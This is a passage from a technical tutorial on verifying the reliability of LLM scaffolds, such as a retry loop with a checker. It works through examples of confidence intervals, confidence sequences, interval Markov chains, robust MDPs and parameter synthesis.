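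Three separate 95% intervals do not give a 95% guarantee for the loop, because any of them could be wrong. The error budget is the total probability of error that the team is willing to accept, and the intervals have to share it. Dividing 5% equally leaves 1.67% for each interval, so each needs a confidence level of 98.33%:

| Rate | Data | Estimate | 98.33% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
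| *p* | 60 of 100 drafts correct | 0.60 | 0.476 to 0.716 |
| *a* | 54 of 60 correct drafts accepted | 0.90 | 0.770 to 0.971 |
| *b* | 4 of 40 wrong drafts accepted | 0.10 | 0.020 to 0.269 |

By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the three error probabilities, so all three are right with probability at least 95%. The loop's success probability is lowest, at 0.722, when *p* and *a* are at their lower ends and *b* is at its upper end, and highest, at 0.992, at the opposite ends. This joint 95% interval is too wide to show whether the loop meets a requirement of 0.9. If the proportions stayed the same, raising the lower end to 0.902 would take about 2,000 labelled drafts.

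Some refinements tighten the result without more data. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that when states are sampled independently, their confidence levels multiply, so each interval needs a level of only 0.95^(1/3). That raises the lower end from 0.722 to 0.723. Putting each interval's whole share of the allowed error on its harmful end raises the lower end to 0.751, if the team decided on this beforehand. Rates that cannot affect the answer need no share. If *b* is known to be 0, the uncapped loop always succeeds for any positive *p* and *a*, so there is nothing to estimate. In a loop with a cap of three, the single rate *p* needs only one share, even though it governs three states.

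Estimating the success probability directly, instead of combining separate rates, narrows the interval the most. In the uncapped loop, the success probability is the probability that an accepted draft is correct, and 54 of the 58 accepted drafts in the data are correct. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.833 to 0.981, much narrower than the joint interval, which has to allow for the unlikely case that all three rates are at their worst ends at once. The direct estimate is therefore better for a finished scaffold that the team can run and label from start to finish. Separate intervals are more useful during design, because the team can put them into a new formula for a different cap or an added fallback model without collecting complete runs of every variant.

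### States with several outcomes

A state with two outcomes needs only one interval, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. A checker that can accept, reject or time out has three outcomes. Estimating two of the probabilities and subtracting them from 1 doubles the margin of error for the third, so modellers usually compute an interval for each outcome and divide the state's share of the budget among the intervals. They can also split the state into two yes/no steps, where the first is whether the checker times out and the second is whether it accepts if it hasn't timed out. Meggendorfer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such splitting minimises the number of samples needed to prove a property.

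### Intervals for cost

The expected number of attempts is 1/*q*, and estimating *q* requires no labels. With 58 acceptances in 100, the 95% interval for *q* is 0.477 to 0.678, so the uncapped loop takes between 1.47 and 2.10 attempts on average. A team can therefore bound the expected number of calls from ordinary logs, even though those logs contain almost no information about correctness.

Confidence intervals are harder to compute for token counts because the counts do not follow a binomial distribution. Budde and colleagues note that no sound method exists for estimating the mean of a quantity with no known upper limit. A limit on output length provides an upper limit for a single call, so Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to the scaled counts. Budde and colleagues instead recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution and gives useful intervals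 even when the assumed limit is far too high.

### Formal verification with confidence intervals

The joint calculation for the loop is a small case of a general method. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, set out the theory, and Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, present a tool of that name that automates it. The method has three stages:

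1. Compute confidence intervals for the unknown transition probabilities from counts of observed transitions.
2. Derive the solution function for the property of interest.
3. Find the smallest and largest values of this function over all rates within the intervals, with the probabilities leaving each state adding up to 1.

If every interval contains its true rate, the third stage searches a set of rates that includes the true ones, so the property's true value lies between the smallest and largest values over that set. The resulting interval therefore contains the true value at least as often as all the rate intervals are correct together. In the running example, the extremes lie at the ends of the rate intervals because success always rises with *p* and *a* and falls with *b*. They can lie elsewhere for other formulas, so FACT uses a numerical optimiser.

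The tool paper illustrates this with a service that times out with probability *x*. The caller retries a timed-out request with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up, so the request fails with probability 9*x*/(10 − *x*). The data are 3,747 successes and 125 timeouts. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for *x* gives a failure probability between 0.024 and 0.035.

The main case study in the 2015 paper is a web application with five states whose outgoing probabilities are unknown. With 10,000 simulated observations per state, Calinescu and colleagues could show at the 94% confidence level, but not at 95%, that the application handles at least 65% of requests without the database or the file server. Another requirement was a success probability of at least 0.995. The true value was less than 0.005 above that threshold, and showing that the application met it at the 99% level took 100,000 observations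 per state. Teams that want to prove a very high success rate will probably need many observations too, because the margin between the requirement and the true rate is necessarily tiny.

FACT can also divide the error budget unevenly, giving a larger share to a rate that has few observations or strongly affects the result. It tries random adjustments and keeps the narrowest interval. In one example, a property had to be at least 0.02, and its interval shrank from 0.0195–0.0461 to 0.0208–0.0449, so the requirement went from undecided to satisfied. This slightly overstates the confidence in the result, because the proof assumes that the division is chosen before seeing the data used to compute the interval. A team could avoid the problem by choosing the division from a small pilot sample that it then discards.

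FACT computes its intervals from quantiles of the normal distribution, so they are less trustworthy for small counts. The theory allows any sound interval instead, including Clopper-Pearson with a divided budget.

### Choosing which rate to sample next

When a result is undecided, the team has to collect more data, but some rates deserve more effort than others. In the joint calculation, varying *a* across its interval while holding the other rates at their estimates changes the success probability by only 0.015, compared with 0.067 for *p* and 0.151 for *b*. This makes *b* the most important rate in the loop, and four false acceptances are evidently too few to estimate it well.

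*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) presents VERACITY, a tool that automates this choice. It works in rounds, each with a fixed testing budget. Each component's share of the budget is proportional to the sum of the absolute derivatives of the property with respect to that component's rates, evaluated at the current estimates. Dividing this share by the cost of one test gives the number of tests. When several requirements are undecided, those with wide intervals centred near the required value count for more. A requirement that looks close to being disproved gets the whole round's budget, because one violation is enough to end the process.

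For the running example, the derivatives are 0.27, 0.07 and 0.64. About 27% of the budget would go to *p*, 7% to *a* and 65% to *b*. But observing *b* requires a wrong draft, and at *p* = 0.6 the model produces one in every 2.5 drafts on average. The team could save money by planting errors in correct drafts, but the checker may catch planted errors more or less often than the model's own.

In a simulated medical-assistance system with three services, VERACITY verified three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000, compared with 125,000 when it divided each round of testing equally among the services. No strategy can be best in every case. If two services must both work and one never does, testing only the broken one has the lowest testing cost, but nobody knows in advance which one is broken. The rule also ignores how much data each rate already has, so it would keep testing a sensitive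 rate after thousands of observations.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A more serious flaw in VERACITY is that it recomputes its intervals at the same confidence level after every round and stops as soon as they show whether the requirements are met. A 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If the team computes one after 100 drafts and another after 200, the chance that at least one misses the true success rate can be as high as 10%. A team that stops at the first favourable interval may be stopping because of such an error.

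If sampling can continue without limit, the guarantee disappears. Kueffner and colleagues prove this for all the common fixed-sample intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson. At strict enough confidence levels, there are true rates that the interval is certain to exclude at some sample size. This happens because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed fraction will differ from the true rate by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√*n* infinitely often as *n* grows. Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in most earlier algorithms that learn an MDP from samples and keep sampling until the result is precise enough.

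The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size beforehand. A team that wants to look several times can instead divide the error budget among a planned series of looks. If look number *i* gets the share 6/(π²*i*²), the shares add up to 1, and a 5% budget allows 3.0% for the first look, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third. Shares that halve at every look can also add up to 1, but they shrink so quickly that, when the looks are equally spaced, the interval widths do not approach zero as the team collects more data.

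### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true rate. The team can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

One way to build such a sequence is to bet against every candidate rate *x*. For each *x*, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and uses the drafts seen so far to predict the chance that the next draft is correct. After the draft, the gambler multiplies the stake by the predicted probability of the observed outcome and divides it by that outcome's probability under *x*. If *x* is the true rate, the expected stake stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The method discards every *x* against which the stake has exceeded 1/δ, which is 20 at the 95% level, and the remaining rates form the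 interval.

Suppose the gambler predicts success with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* successes in *n* drafts. For 60 correct drafts in 100, the interval is then 0.441 to 0.746. It is about one and a half times as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval because it allows sampling to stop at any time. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the wider interval lowers the guaranteed success probability from 0.899 to 0.876.

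Kueffner and colleagues also apply the bet to all of a state's outcomes at once, which avoids dividing the state's budget among them. Their ValueTest searches the distributions that the bets have not ruled out for the one with the worst expected result. On simulated distributions, it was sometimes more precise than a Clopper-Pearson calculation for a single fixed sample size, even though its result is valid at every sample size.

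They then compared 20 methods on 16 standard MDP models, counting the samples each needed to reach a given precision. A method's score is the average ratio of its sample count to that of the best method on each model. ValueTest scored 1.3 and two related tests scored 1.5, while the only earlier method they considered sound scored 50. Better statistics account for only part of this gap. The earlier method updates only after batches of samples that start in the hundreds of thousands, and a comparable method with batches starting in the hundreds scored 22. The new methods also use their running estimates to steer sampling towards promising actions, which is impossible in a finished scaffold with no choices. A team with a fixed scaffold should therefore expect a smaller reduction in samples, although the protection against early stopping still applies in full.

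### Bayesian credible intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believes about *p* before the experiment, and updates it with the data. It gives a credible interval that contains *p* with probability 95%, which is how people often misread a confidence interval. If all values of *p* are equally likely beforehand, 60 correct drafts in 100 give a 95% credible interval of 0.502 to 0.691. Meeting the 90% requirement takes a *p* above 0.5 when *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, so the loop that narrowly failed with Clopper-Pearson now passes. The probability that *p* is above 0.5 is 0.977. These probabilities are only as reliable as the prior, and the method's coverage can fall below 95% for particular true rates. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for a general system. Measurements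 of earlier versions of the same model might justify one for a scaffold, if the new version resembles the old ones. The betting method can use the same measurements with less risk, because its guarantee holds for any prior and a bad one only makes the interval wider.

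## Worst-case and best-case results when rates lie in intervals

With confidence intervals for *p*, *a* and *b*, the retry loop's success probability was between 0.722 and 0.992. That calculation used the solution function, which can be too large to handle for a workflow with thirty unknown rates. The calculation is also harder when a state has three or more outcomes, because their probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot always all take the worst values in their intervals at once. An interval Markov chain avoids both problems because its bounds can be computed one state at a time.

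*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) defines an interval Markov chain by a finite set of states, an initial state and a function that assigns an interval of probabilities to each pair of states. A missing transition has the interval [0, 0]. At each state, the lower ends of the outgoing intervals must add up to at most 1 and the upper ends to at least 1, since otherwise no probability distribution fits them. Intervals that an expert writes by hand may fail this condition, but confidence intervals that contain the observed fractions always meet it, because the fractions add up to 1.

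For example, a scaffold step might finish a task with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, repeat with probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and fail permanently with probability between 0.05 and 0.2.

### Fixed probabilities or new ones at every visit

Under the once-and-for-all reading, an interval chain stands for one ordinary Markov chain whose fixed probabilities lie within the intervals. Under the at-every-step reading, the probabilities can take new values within the intervals each time the run visits a state, and these values can depend on everything that has happened so far. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) calls the first reading the uncertain Markov chain and the second the interval MDP. A model with a constant but unknown success rate fits the once-and-for-all reading. The at-every-step reading also covers a rate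 that drifts, for instance as the conversation gets longer.

Bart and colleagues proved that the lowest and highest reachability probabilities are the same under both readings, even though the at-every-step reading allows more behaviour. The chance of eventual success from a state does not depend on how the run got there. The probabilities that minimise this chance on the first visit therefore also minimise it on every later visit, and changing them between visits cannot lower it further. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), credits Iyengar with a similar result for expected rewards, which also covers expected costs.

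The worst-case success probability therefore remains valid when the rate varies from one attempt to the next, as long as the rate stays inside its interval whatever happened before. This condition is hard to meet because an interval estimated from pooled calls describes the average rate, and the rate after three rejections may be well below that average.

The two readings can give different results when a property depends on timing. In the example, the probability of finishing on exactly the second attempt lies between 0.12 and 0.22 if the probabilities are fixed, and between 0.10 and 0.28 if they can change between attempts. Reaching 0.28 requires a retry probability of 0.4 at the first attempt and a finish probability of 0.7 at the second, and no single distribution can have both. A deadline alone does not always cause a difference. The probability of finishing within two attempts lies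 between 0.65 and 0.875 under both readings, because the same distribution is worst at both attempts.

The two readings can also give different results when the order of events matters. Dutreix and Coogan study ω-regular properties, which describe patterns in runs that may never end, such as a service repeatedly returning to its idle state. They pair the chain with an automaton that records the relevant part of the run's history. Under the at-every-step reading, the probabilities at a state of the original chain can then depend on the recorded history, which fixed probabilities rule out.

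In a scaffold with a cap on attempts, the state includes the attempt number, so a run visits each state at most once. The two readings therefore give the same results for every property, although both let the rate differ between attempts.

### The robust Bellman equation

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors. Let *V*(*s*) be the lowest probability of eventual success from state *s*. It is 1 at the successful ending and 0 at every other ending. At the remaining states,

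*V*(*s*) = min Σ *P*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the successors *s*′ and the minimum over all distributions *P* that fit the intervals at *s*. If several functions solve the equation, the smallest non-negative one is correct. The best case uses a maximum instead. For the worst expected cost, one adds the cost of the state and again takes a maximum.

The minimum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but finding it takes little more than sorting the successors. The algorithm given by Suilen and colleagues amounts to four steps:

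1. Sort the successors by their current values, lowest first.
2. Assign every successor its lower bound.
3. Subtract these lower bounds from 1 to find the probability still to be handed out.
4. Raise the first successor to its upper bound, then the next, and continue until the remaining probability runs out.

This works because moving probability from a better successor to a worse one always lowers the average. The best case uses the reverse order.

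In the example, failing has value 0, finishing has value 1 and retrying has a value in between. The lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves a probability of 0.25 to assign. In the worst case, 0.15 of this goes to failing, which reaches its upper bound of 0.2. The other 0.10 goes to retrying, and finishing stays at its lower bound. In the best case, 0.20 goes to finishing and 0.05 to retrying.

| Outcome | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
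|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Retry | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Fail | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Eventual success | | 0.714 | 0.933 |

The worst case solves *V* = 0.5 + 0.3*V*, so *V* = 0.5/0.7 = 0.714. The best case is 0.7/0.75 = 0.933.

Different distributions give the lowest success probability and the highest expected number of attempts. The expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − r), where r is the retry probability. It peaks at 1.67, when r is 0.4, but is only 1.43 in the chain with the lowest success probability. A team can still promise at least 71.4% success and at most 1.67 attempts on average, because each bound holds for every chain in the set, though no single chain attains both. The average number of attempts per finished task equals 1 divided by the finish probability, and its worst case is 2. Dividing 1.67 by 0.714 gives a looser bound of 2.33,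 so a team that cares about this ratio should bound it directly.

### When to stop iterating

In a larger chain, the values that determine the sorting order are not known in advance. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation repeatedly. For the worst case in the example, starting from 0 and from 1 gives:

| Iterations | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
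|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.8000 |
| 2 | 0.6500 | 0.7400 |
| 3 | 0.6950 | 0.7220 |
| 4 | 0.7085 | 0.7166 |
| 5 | 0.7126 | 0.7150 |
| 6 | 0.7138 | 0.7145 |

The values that start from 0 never exceed the true worst case, so stopping early gives a guarantee that is correct but weaker than necessary. Stopping early is unsafe for the best case, because a value that is too low is not an upper bound.

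A common rule is to stop once an iteration changes the values by less than some tolerance. This can give a badly wrong result when a loop is slow. Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.0005, fails with probability 0.0005 and otherwise retries, so the true success probability is 0.5. The first iteration raises the value from 0 to 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, the rule stops there and returns 0.0005.

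Running both the lower and the upper sequence and stopping when the gap between them is small avoids this error. In the example, each iteration multiplies the gap by 0.3, and the gap is below 0.001 after six iterations. Suilen and colleagues list several methods for ordinary MDPs that address accuracy and convergence, including interval iteration, which works this way.

With intervals, the upper sequence can stay above the true value if some allowed probabilities keep the run going forever. This happens in the retry loop with a perfect checker when the interval for *p* runs from 0 to 0.168, as it does after 20 wrong drafts in a row. The upper sequence stays at 1 and the lower sequence at 0, so the gap never closes, although the true worst case is 0, at *p* = 0. Suilen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a lower bound above zero for every possible transition, which makes all allowed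 values graph-preserving. In an MDP, this requirement is not enough, because a policy can still loop forever, for example by repeating a "wait" action.

For a chain without choices, solving the ordinary chain given by the inner step's selected distributions exactly provides an upper bound on the worst-case success probability, without the upper sequence. The bound holds because this chain belongs to the set. In the example, the second iteration gives a lower bound of 0.650, and the chain it selects gives an upper bound of 0.714. With the perfect checker, the selected chain has *p* = 0, and both bounds are 0.

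Most theory in this area concerns discounted reward, in which a reward received *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ below 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each iteration then multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 66 iterations reduce any initial error by a factor of at least 1,000. Discounting has the same effect as cancelling the run with probability 1 − γ at every step. A scaffold's success probability involves no such cancellation, so this error bound doesn't apply to it.

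For a capped scaffold, one starts with the last attempt and works backwards, applying the inner step once per state. This gives an exact result without a stopping rule.

### Choosing between models

Suppose the scaffold can choose which model to call. A robust MDP has a set of possible distributions for each state and action, and evaluates every policy against the worst of them. The literature calls the imaginary opponent who picks the distributions "nature". For the highest success probability that a policy can guarantee, the Bellman equation becomes

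*V*(*s*) = max min Σ *P*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′),

with the maximum over the actions available at *s* and the minimum over the distributions allowed for the chosen action.

Suppose that, for a single call, model A has a success rate between 0.5 and 0.9, and model B between 0.62 and 0.70. A has the higher midpoint (0.70 against 0.66), but B has the better worst case (0.62 against 0.50). Intervals like these might come from about 25 test calls to A and about 550 to B, so B ranks higher in the worst case partly because it has been tested more. Ranking by worst case is reasonable if the team has to commit to a guarantee today. If the team can still run tests, it should probably run them on A, whose true rate may be as high as 0.9.

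The scaffold also affects the comparison. In the uncapped retry loop with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the worst-case success probabilities are 0.900 with A and 0.936 with B. The checker reduces the gap from 12 percentage points to less than 4. If a draft from A costs 0.5, a draft from B costs 1 and each check costs 0.874, the worst-case expected costs are 2.75 with A and 3.14 with B. A is now the robust choice for cost, but B is still the robust choice for success.

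The guarantee holds even if the team chooses a policy after seeing the data. If the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty set with probability at least 95%, the chosen policy does at least as well as its computed worst case with at least that probability. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise. The 95% must apply jointly to the intervals for all the models compared, including those the team rejects.

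### Rectangularity

Rectangularity, or more specifically (*s*,*a*)-rectangularity, is the assumption that the uncertain probabilities at each state and action can vary independently of those elsewhere. Separate intervals satisfy it. The weaker *s*-rectangularity allows links between the probabilities for different actions at the same state, but not between states.

The Bellman equation takes a separate minimum at each state, which gives the right answer only if all these minima can occur together. Rectangularity guarantees that they can. Grand-Clément explains that finding the worst case for a fixed policy is itself an ordinary MDP, in which nature chooses among the allowed distributions. Standard MDP algorithms then apply.

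Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Grand-Clément's proof uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. Each point becomes a state, and nature may choose any probabilities along the network's connections, provided that the probabilities leading into each state also add up to 1. This condition violates rectangularity because it links the states to one another. The only reward is for being at the starting state, so nature minimizes the reward by making returns as late as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities limits the average return time to the number of states. The discounted reward reaches its lowest conceivable value only if every return takes exactly that long, which is possible only if the network has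 a Hamiltonian cycle. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a cycle exists.

Rectangularity can make the bound pessimistic. Suppose that *p* = 0.6 and the checker's strictness on new tasks is unknown. Its acceptance rate *a* for correct drafts lies between 0.70 and 0.95, and its acceptance rate *b* for wrong ones lies between 0.05 and 0.30. Separate intervals allow *a* = 0.70 together with *b* = 0.30, which gives a success probability of 0.778. But a stricter checker would presumably reject more drafts of both kinds. If *b* always equals *a* − 0.65, the worst case is *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.30, with a success probability of 0.826. In that case, a team that needs 80% could not show with separate intervals that the loop meets the requirement, even though it does.

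The rectangular bound is still correct, and it is tight when changing the parameter in one direction worsens the result in every state, as with *p* in the loop with three attempts. It becomes loose when the same change helps in one state and hurts in another, and avoiding this requires methods that keep the parameter's value the same across states.

When the success rates of different actions are linked, choosing at random can guarantee a better result than always choosing the same action. Suppose that model A solves every coding task and no writing task, model B does the reverse, and the scaffold can't tell the two kinds of task apart. The share of coding tasks is between 0.1 and 0.9. Calling only A or only B guarantees a success rate of just 0.1. Flipping a fair coin to choose between them guarantees 0.5, because any change in the mix of tasks raises one model's success rate by as much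 as it lowers the other's. Under (*s*,*a*)-rectangularity, the mix could be different for A and B, so the coin would guarantee only 0.1.

The figure of 0.5 assumes that nature sets the mix without seeing the result of the coin flip. Suilen and colleagues warn that papers often leave this assumption implicit, although it can change both the best policy and its value. The assumption seems safe here because incoming tasks do not depend on the scaffold's coin flip.

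Rectangularity also affects whether a policy should use memory. With (*s*,*a*)-rectangular intervals and discounted reward, some best policy always takes the same action in the same state, so remembering earlier outcomes cannot improve the guarantee. With more general sets, Grand-Clément shows that the best policy may have to depend on the run's history. One reason is that earlier outcomes can be evidence about a rate that matters again later.

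### L1 balls instead of intervals

A model can limit the whole distribution with an L1 ball instead of limiting each probability with its own interval. The ball contains every distribution *P* whose absolute differences |*P*(*s*′) − *P̂*(*s*′)| from an estimate *P̂* sum to at most a radius *d*. Total increases must equal total decreases, so at most *d*/2 of the probability can move from some outcomes to others.

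The inner step is again greedy. It adds *d*/2 to the successor with the lowest value, or less if that would exceed 1, and takes the same amount from the other successors, starting with the highest-valued. With estimates of 0.6 for finishing, 0.3 for retrying and 0.1 for failing, a radius of 0.2 gives worst-case probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Eventual success then has probability 0.714, the same as with the intervals. The best case differs from the interval result because it moves all of the 0.1 away from failing, which makes eventual success certain.

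These results agree so closely because an L1 ball over three outcomes is also a set of intervals. The changes to the three probabilities add up to zero, so the largest change is as big as the other two combined. Limiting their total size to *d* is therefore the same as limiting each to *d*/2. The L1 ball here matches the earlier intervals, except that its lower bound for failing is 0 instead of 0.05.

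With more outcomes, the two kinds of set differ. Suilen and colleagues mention the Weissman bound as a way to get confidence sets for whole distributions. Its common form gives a radius of √(2 ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ)/*n*) for *m* outcomes, *n* observations and error probability δ. Suppose a router sends each task to one of ten tools, five that always succeed and five that always fail, and that it picked each tool ten times in 100 observations. At the 95% level, Hoeffding intervals with an equally divided error budget allow each tool a probability between 0 and 0.273. All the probability could then fall on the five bad tools, so the worst-case success probability is 0. The Weissman radius is 0.446, so at most half of that, 0.223, can move from the good tools to the bad ones, and the worst case is 0.5 − 0.223 = 0.277.

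For a single outcome, however, the intervals give a tighter upper limit. The limit for one particular bad tool is 0.273 with the intervals and 0.323 with the L1 ball. Intervals are therefore more useful when one rare outcome matters most, and L1 balls are more useful when many outcomes could shift together.

### How hard the problems are

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with input size. Problems in P have algorithms that run in polynomial time. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory, but may take far longer than polynomial time.

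Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, settles several open cases for discounted reward. The results cover polytopes, which are bounded sets described by linear inequalities. Intervals and L1 balls both fit this description without a large increase in size. The table includes these results, together with the hardness result above and one that Suilen and colleagues report for finite sets of MDPs:

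| Question | Uncertainty | Objective | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a given policy reach a threshold? | (*s*,*a*)-rectangular polytopes | Discounted reward | In P |
| Does any policy reach it? | (*s*,*a*)-rectangular polytopes | Discounted reward | In NP |
| Does any policy reach it? | *s*-rectangular polytopes | Discounted reward | In PSPACE |
| Can nature push a given policy down to a threshold? | General convex sets | Discounted reward | NP-hard |
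| Does any policy succeed in every MDP? | A finite set of MDPs | Reaching a target with probability 1 | PSPACE-complete |

For a fixed policy, Pérez turns the worst-case calculation into a linear program of polynomial size. This extends an earlier polynomial-time method for interval Markov chains. Membership in NP follows because some best policy is deterministic and uses no memory, so it has a short description that can be checked with the linear program.

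Nobody knows whether the second question in the table is also in P. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve parity games, in which two players move a token around a graph forever. Whether parity games have a polynomial-time algorithm is a long-standing open problem, so the status of the second question seems unlikely to be settled soon.

Pérez proves that robust policy iteration nevertheless runs in polynomial time when the discount factor γ is fixed. The algorithm evaluates a policy against the worst case, switches to better actions and repeats until nothing improves. The bound on the number of rounds grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Pérez cites a stronger result for L∞ sets, which limit the largest change in any one probability. With γ fixed, the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the model, however many digits its numbers have.

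These discounted results do not directly cover the success probability of an uncapped scaffold. For a capped scaffold with separate intervals, the worst-case and best-case success probabilities are easy to compute, because working backwards takes one inner step for each action at each state. The computation is hard when loops have no cap or when states share unknown rates.

Suilen and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, the model checkers PRISM and Storm had basic support for interval MDPs, and the Julia package IntervalMDP.jl was in development. They describe robust policy iteration as the apparently preferred method because it solves the inner problem less often than value iteration does, but they knew of no extensive experiment that confirmed this advantage. With plain intervals, solving the inner problem only requires a sort, so the difference may well be small for a typical scaffold.

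## Finding the rates for which a guarantee holds

Worst-case analysis starts with intervals for the rates and ends with a bound on the outcome. A designer often needs the reverse. The retry loop has to succeed 90% of the time, say, and the question is how good the model and the checker must be. The literature calls this parameter synthesis, and Jansen and colleagues divide it into several tasks:

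- *Feasibility* means finding one set of rates in a region that meets the requirement, or showing that there is none. A designer can use it to reject a scaffold that would fall short even with the best model on the market.
- *Region verification* means checking whether every set of rates in the region meets the requirement. The region is accepting if all of them do and rejecting if none does.
- *Partitioning* means dividing a region into accepting parts, rejecting parts and an undecided remainder. An exact partition has no remainder. An approximate one stops when the decided parts cover a chosen share of the region, often 95%.

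Feasibility can be decided by verifying the opposite requirement, and vice versa, because a region contains no satisfying rates exactly when every point in it meets the opposite requirement. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) calls a region inconsistent if it contains both satisfying and violating rates. An algorithm may leave a region undecided because the region is inconsistent or because the algorithm's bounds are too loose.

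### When one corner settles a whole box

In the uncapped loop, the requirement is *pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) ≥ 0.9. Multiplying by the denominator and collecting terms gives *pa* ≥ 9(1 − *p*)*b*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≥ 9*b*/(*a* + 9*b*).

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the model's *p* must be at least 0.5 to guarantee a 90% chance of success, or odds of 9 to 1. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, and with the same checker, *p* must then be at least 0.917.

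This inequality exactly partitions the whole parameter space, but few chains have a formula this simple. A more general approach uses monotonicity, which means that the outcome only rises or only falls as a rate increases. For the loop, ranking the states by their chance of eventual success shows this without calculus. *Accepted and correct* ranks highest, followed by *correct draft*, *drafting*, *wrong draft* and *accepted and wrong*. Raising *p* moves probability from *wrong draft* to *correct draft*, which ranks higher. Raising *a* moves it from *drafting* to the best ending, and raising *b* moves it from *drafting* to the worst. Since the ranking is the same for all rates, the chance of success always rises with *p* and *a* and falls with *b*.

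The worst point of any box is therefore the corner with the lowest *p*, the lowest *a* and the highest *b*. Suppose *p* is between 0.6 and 0.8, *a* between 0.85 and 0.95, and *b* between 0.05 and 0.12. Success at the worst corner is 0.914, so the whole box is accepting. If *b* could be as high as 0.15, the worst corner would give 0.895 and the box would be inconsistent, because its best corner still gives 0.987.

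The worst corner depends on the requirement. If the loop must also average at most two attempts, the worst value of *b* is its lowest, because a stricter checker causes more retries. In the first box, the average is highest at *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.05, where it is 1.89 attempts, so the box meets both requirements. The chance of acceptance per attempt is *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*), so a better model reduces the average number of attempts only if *a* exceeds *b*.

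If region verification succeeds on a box made of joint 95% confidence intervals, the requirement holds with at least 95% confidence. With the joint intervals from 100 labelled drafts, the worst corner failed the 90% requirement. To meet it with *p* and *a* at their lowest values, the upper end of the interval for *b* would have to fall from 0.269 to 0.077. This is below the current estimate of 0.10 for *b*, so collecting more data on *b* alone would probably not be enough.

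Deciding whether an outcome is monotonic in a given rate is hard in general, according to Jansen and colleagues. Tools therefore look for sufficient conditions in the chain's graph, much like the ranking above. Establishing monotonicity greatly reduces the computation needed for verification, but the search isn't always worthwhile.

### Dividing a region by splitting

For partitioning, the usual approach is to check a box and, if it is undecided, cut it into smaller boxes and check those. Suppose *a* is fixed at 0.9, *p* is between 0.35 and 0.75, and *b* is between 0.05 and 0.25. The requirement is then *p* ≥ *b*/(0.1 + *b*), which is a curve through the rectangle. Checking the best and worst corners of each box, and halving both sides of every undecided one, gives:

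| Rounds of splitting | Accepting | Rejecting | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 19% | 38% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 44% | 23% |

The exact shares are 43% accepting and 57% rejecting. Each round roughly halves the undecided area, since only boxes on the curve remain undecided. The three rounds require 45 checks, including the first one on the whole rectangle.

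The number of checks grows quickly with the number of rates. Halving every side of a box produces four smaller boxes when there are two rates and 1,024 when there are ten. Tools test individual points first to avoid wasted checks. If all the sampled points in an area satisfy the requirement, the tool proposes a large box around them and tries to verify that the requirement holds throughout it. If it finds a counterexample, it uses that point to help choose the next box.

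### A rate with opposing effects

Checking one corner fails when raising a rate helps in one state and hurts in another. Suppose a task takes exactly two steps, and after each step the model outputs "done" with probability *y* and "continue" otherwise. The run succeeds only if the model continues after step one and stops after step two, so the success probability is (1 − *y*)*y*.

If *y* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the true success probability ranges from 0.24 at either end to 0.25 in the middle. An interval chain gives a much wider range because it lets *y* differ between steps. Its lowest success probability is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a model that stops with probability 0.6 after step one and 0.4 after step two. Its highest is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, for a model with those two probabilities swapped.

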